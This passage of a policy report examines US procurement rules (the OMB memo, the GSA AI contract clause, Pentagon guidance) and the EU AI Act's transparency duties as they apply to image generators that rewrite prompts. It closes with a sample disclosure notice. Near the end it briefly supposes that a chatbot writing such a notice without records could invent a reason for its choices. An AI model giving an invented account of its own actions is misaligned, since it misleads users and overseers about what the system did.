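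The Office of Management and Budget filled part of this gap. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, its director, Vought (2025), required agencies to request at least four things for language models: an acceptable-use policy; a model, system or data card; resources for users; and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, the types of output that filters block, the vendor's bias tests, and any controls that a reseller has added. When deciding what documentation to request for image tools, agencies must apply the guidance "where practicable".

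None of these documents has to be made public. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

#### The GSA clause

The GSA, which manages federal purchasing contracts, wrote the order's principles into a standard contract clause. The law firm Baker Botts noted that the March 2026 draft named DEI as an example of a prohibited "ideological dogma". The firm warned that the government might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as ideological content, although state laws increasingly require such tests.

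Contractors objected to the June draft mainly because many of them sell or operate models that other companies built. CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or compel "intermediate-step disclosure". For example, a company that resells an image service can't show an agency the rewritten prompt if the developer never returns it. Palantir, a software company, asked the GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026).

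The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, is milder. It requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The law firm Alston & Bird had described the June draft as requiring models to prioritise historical accuracy, but the final clause refers only to "accuracy". It also caps what a contractor pays for removing a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order's value.

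The clause covers chatbots and other products in which a language model is a "material feature" and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A chatbot that draws pictures would normally qualify. An image generator with a hidden rewriter is less certain to qualify, because the parties could disagree about whether the rewriter is a material feature.

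The government can suspend a model at any time, and contractors have seven days to report material changes that increase bias or make outputs less truthful. Adding or removing a diversity instruction could count as such a change, depending on whether officials consider the instruction or the model's unmodified default biased.

Critics find the testing provision vague. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing for bias but told FedScoop that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". The same article, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who thinks officials could still use the accuracy wording to pressure vendors, though less easily than under the drafts.

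#### The Pentagon's guidance

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates: one for choosing how much transparency to require, one for telling vendors what to submit, and one with contract wording. Compliance with the order is mandatory, but buyers can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. Two offices buying the same image service might therefore receive different amounts of information about it.

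### Would a declared diversity default comply?

A vendor might openly state the rule in the sample specification, under which women make up 69% of the nurses in its pictures. That rule could easily fall under the order's definition of DEI, which includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Under the order's neutrality principle, models must not manipulate responses in favour of dogmas such as DEI, with no stated exception. Developers also must not encode ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

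A default that users can see satisfies the second part but might still breach the first. It probably complies, because the order lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing their instructions, and that provision would have little purpose if every disclosed judgment still broke the rules. But the vendor should show the default to the people who make the pictures, because a document in a contracting officer's files isn't "readily accessible" to them.

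Disclosing a change doesn't excuse inaccurate history. If an official asks for a factual picture of the signers of the Declaration of Independence, adding a woman breaches the truth-seeking principle even if a note explains why. A model that draws the ENIAC's first programmers as men by default breaches it too.

The GSA clause is easier to satisfy, since the prompt "a nurse" isn't usually a request for factual information. The vendor could still fail a test for unsolicited ideological content. Matching published workforce figures would be safer than moving halfway towards equal shares, because the vendor could cite them if an official asked why it had chosen that mix.

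### What EU transparency rules cover

The EU's transparency rules mostly concern whether a picture is artificial. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. Organisations that publish deepfakes, meaning pictures that could pass for real people or events, must disclose that the pictures are artificial.

Neither duty covers prompt rewriting. A label can correctly identify a picture of the signers as AI-generated without mentioning that a rewriter changed their race. Developers of general-purpose models must also document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, but this doesn't entitle users to see the revised prompt. The Act has stricter transparency rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but making illustrations doesn't normally count as high-risk.

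### A sample disclosure notice

A provider could go further than any of these rules with a short notice beside the picture. This one assumes the sample specification and a user in the US:

> **About the people in this picture**
>
> You asked for "a nurse reading a chart beside a patient". You didn't describe either person, so our software chose an Asian man as the nurse and an older white woman as the patient. When a request doesn't specify a nurse's sex, we show a woman 69% of the time, halfway between women's share of US nurses (88%) and an even split (50%). The image model received this text: "An Asian male nurse in blue scrubs reads a chart beside an older white woman in a hospital bed, in soft daylight." You can describe the people yourself or turn off automatic choices. With them off, this model draws nearly every nurse as a woman. We last changed this rule on 1 December 2026. You can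 read our test results and full instructions.

The first paragraph could appear under every picture where the software chose who to show, with a link to the rest. Without the warning about turning off automatic choices, users might expect that doing so would give a neutral result.

The provider's software should fill in the notice from its records of the request, the choices it made and the text it sent. A chatbot writing the notice without these records could invent a reason. For a historical request, the notice should instead state the fact that settled the person's race or sex and link to the source.

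Other people may see the picture later without the notice. A provider that stores the EU's machine-readable mark in the image file could also store the notice there, although a screenshot would not include it.
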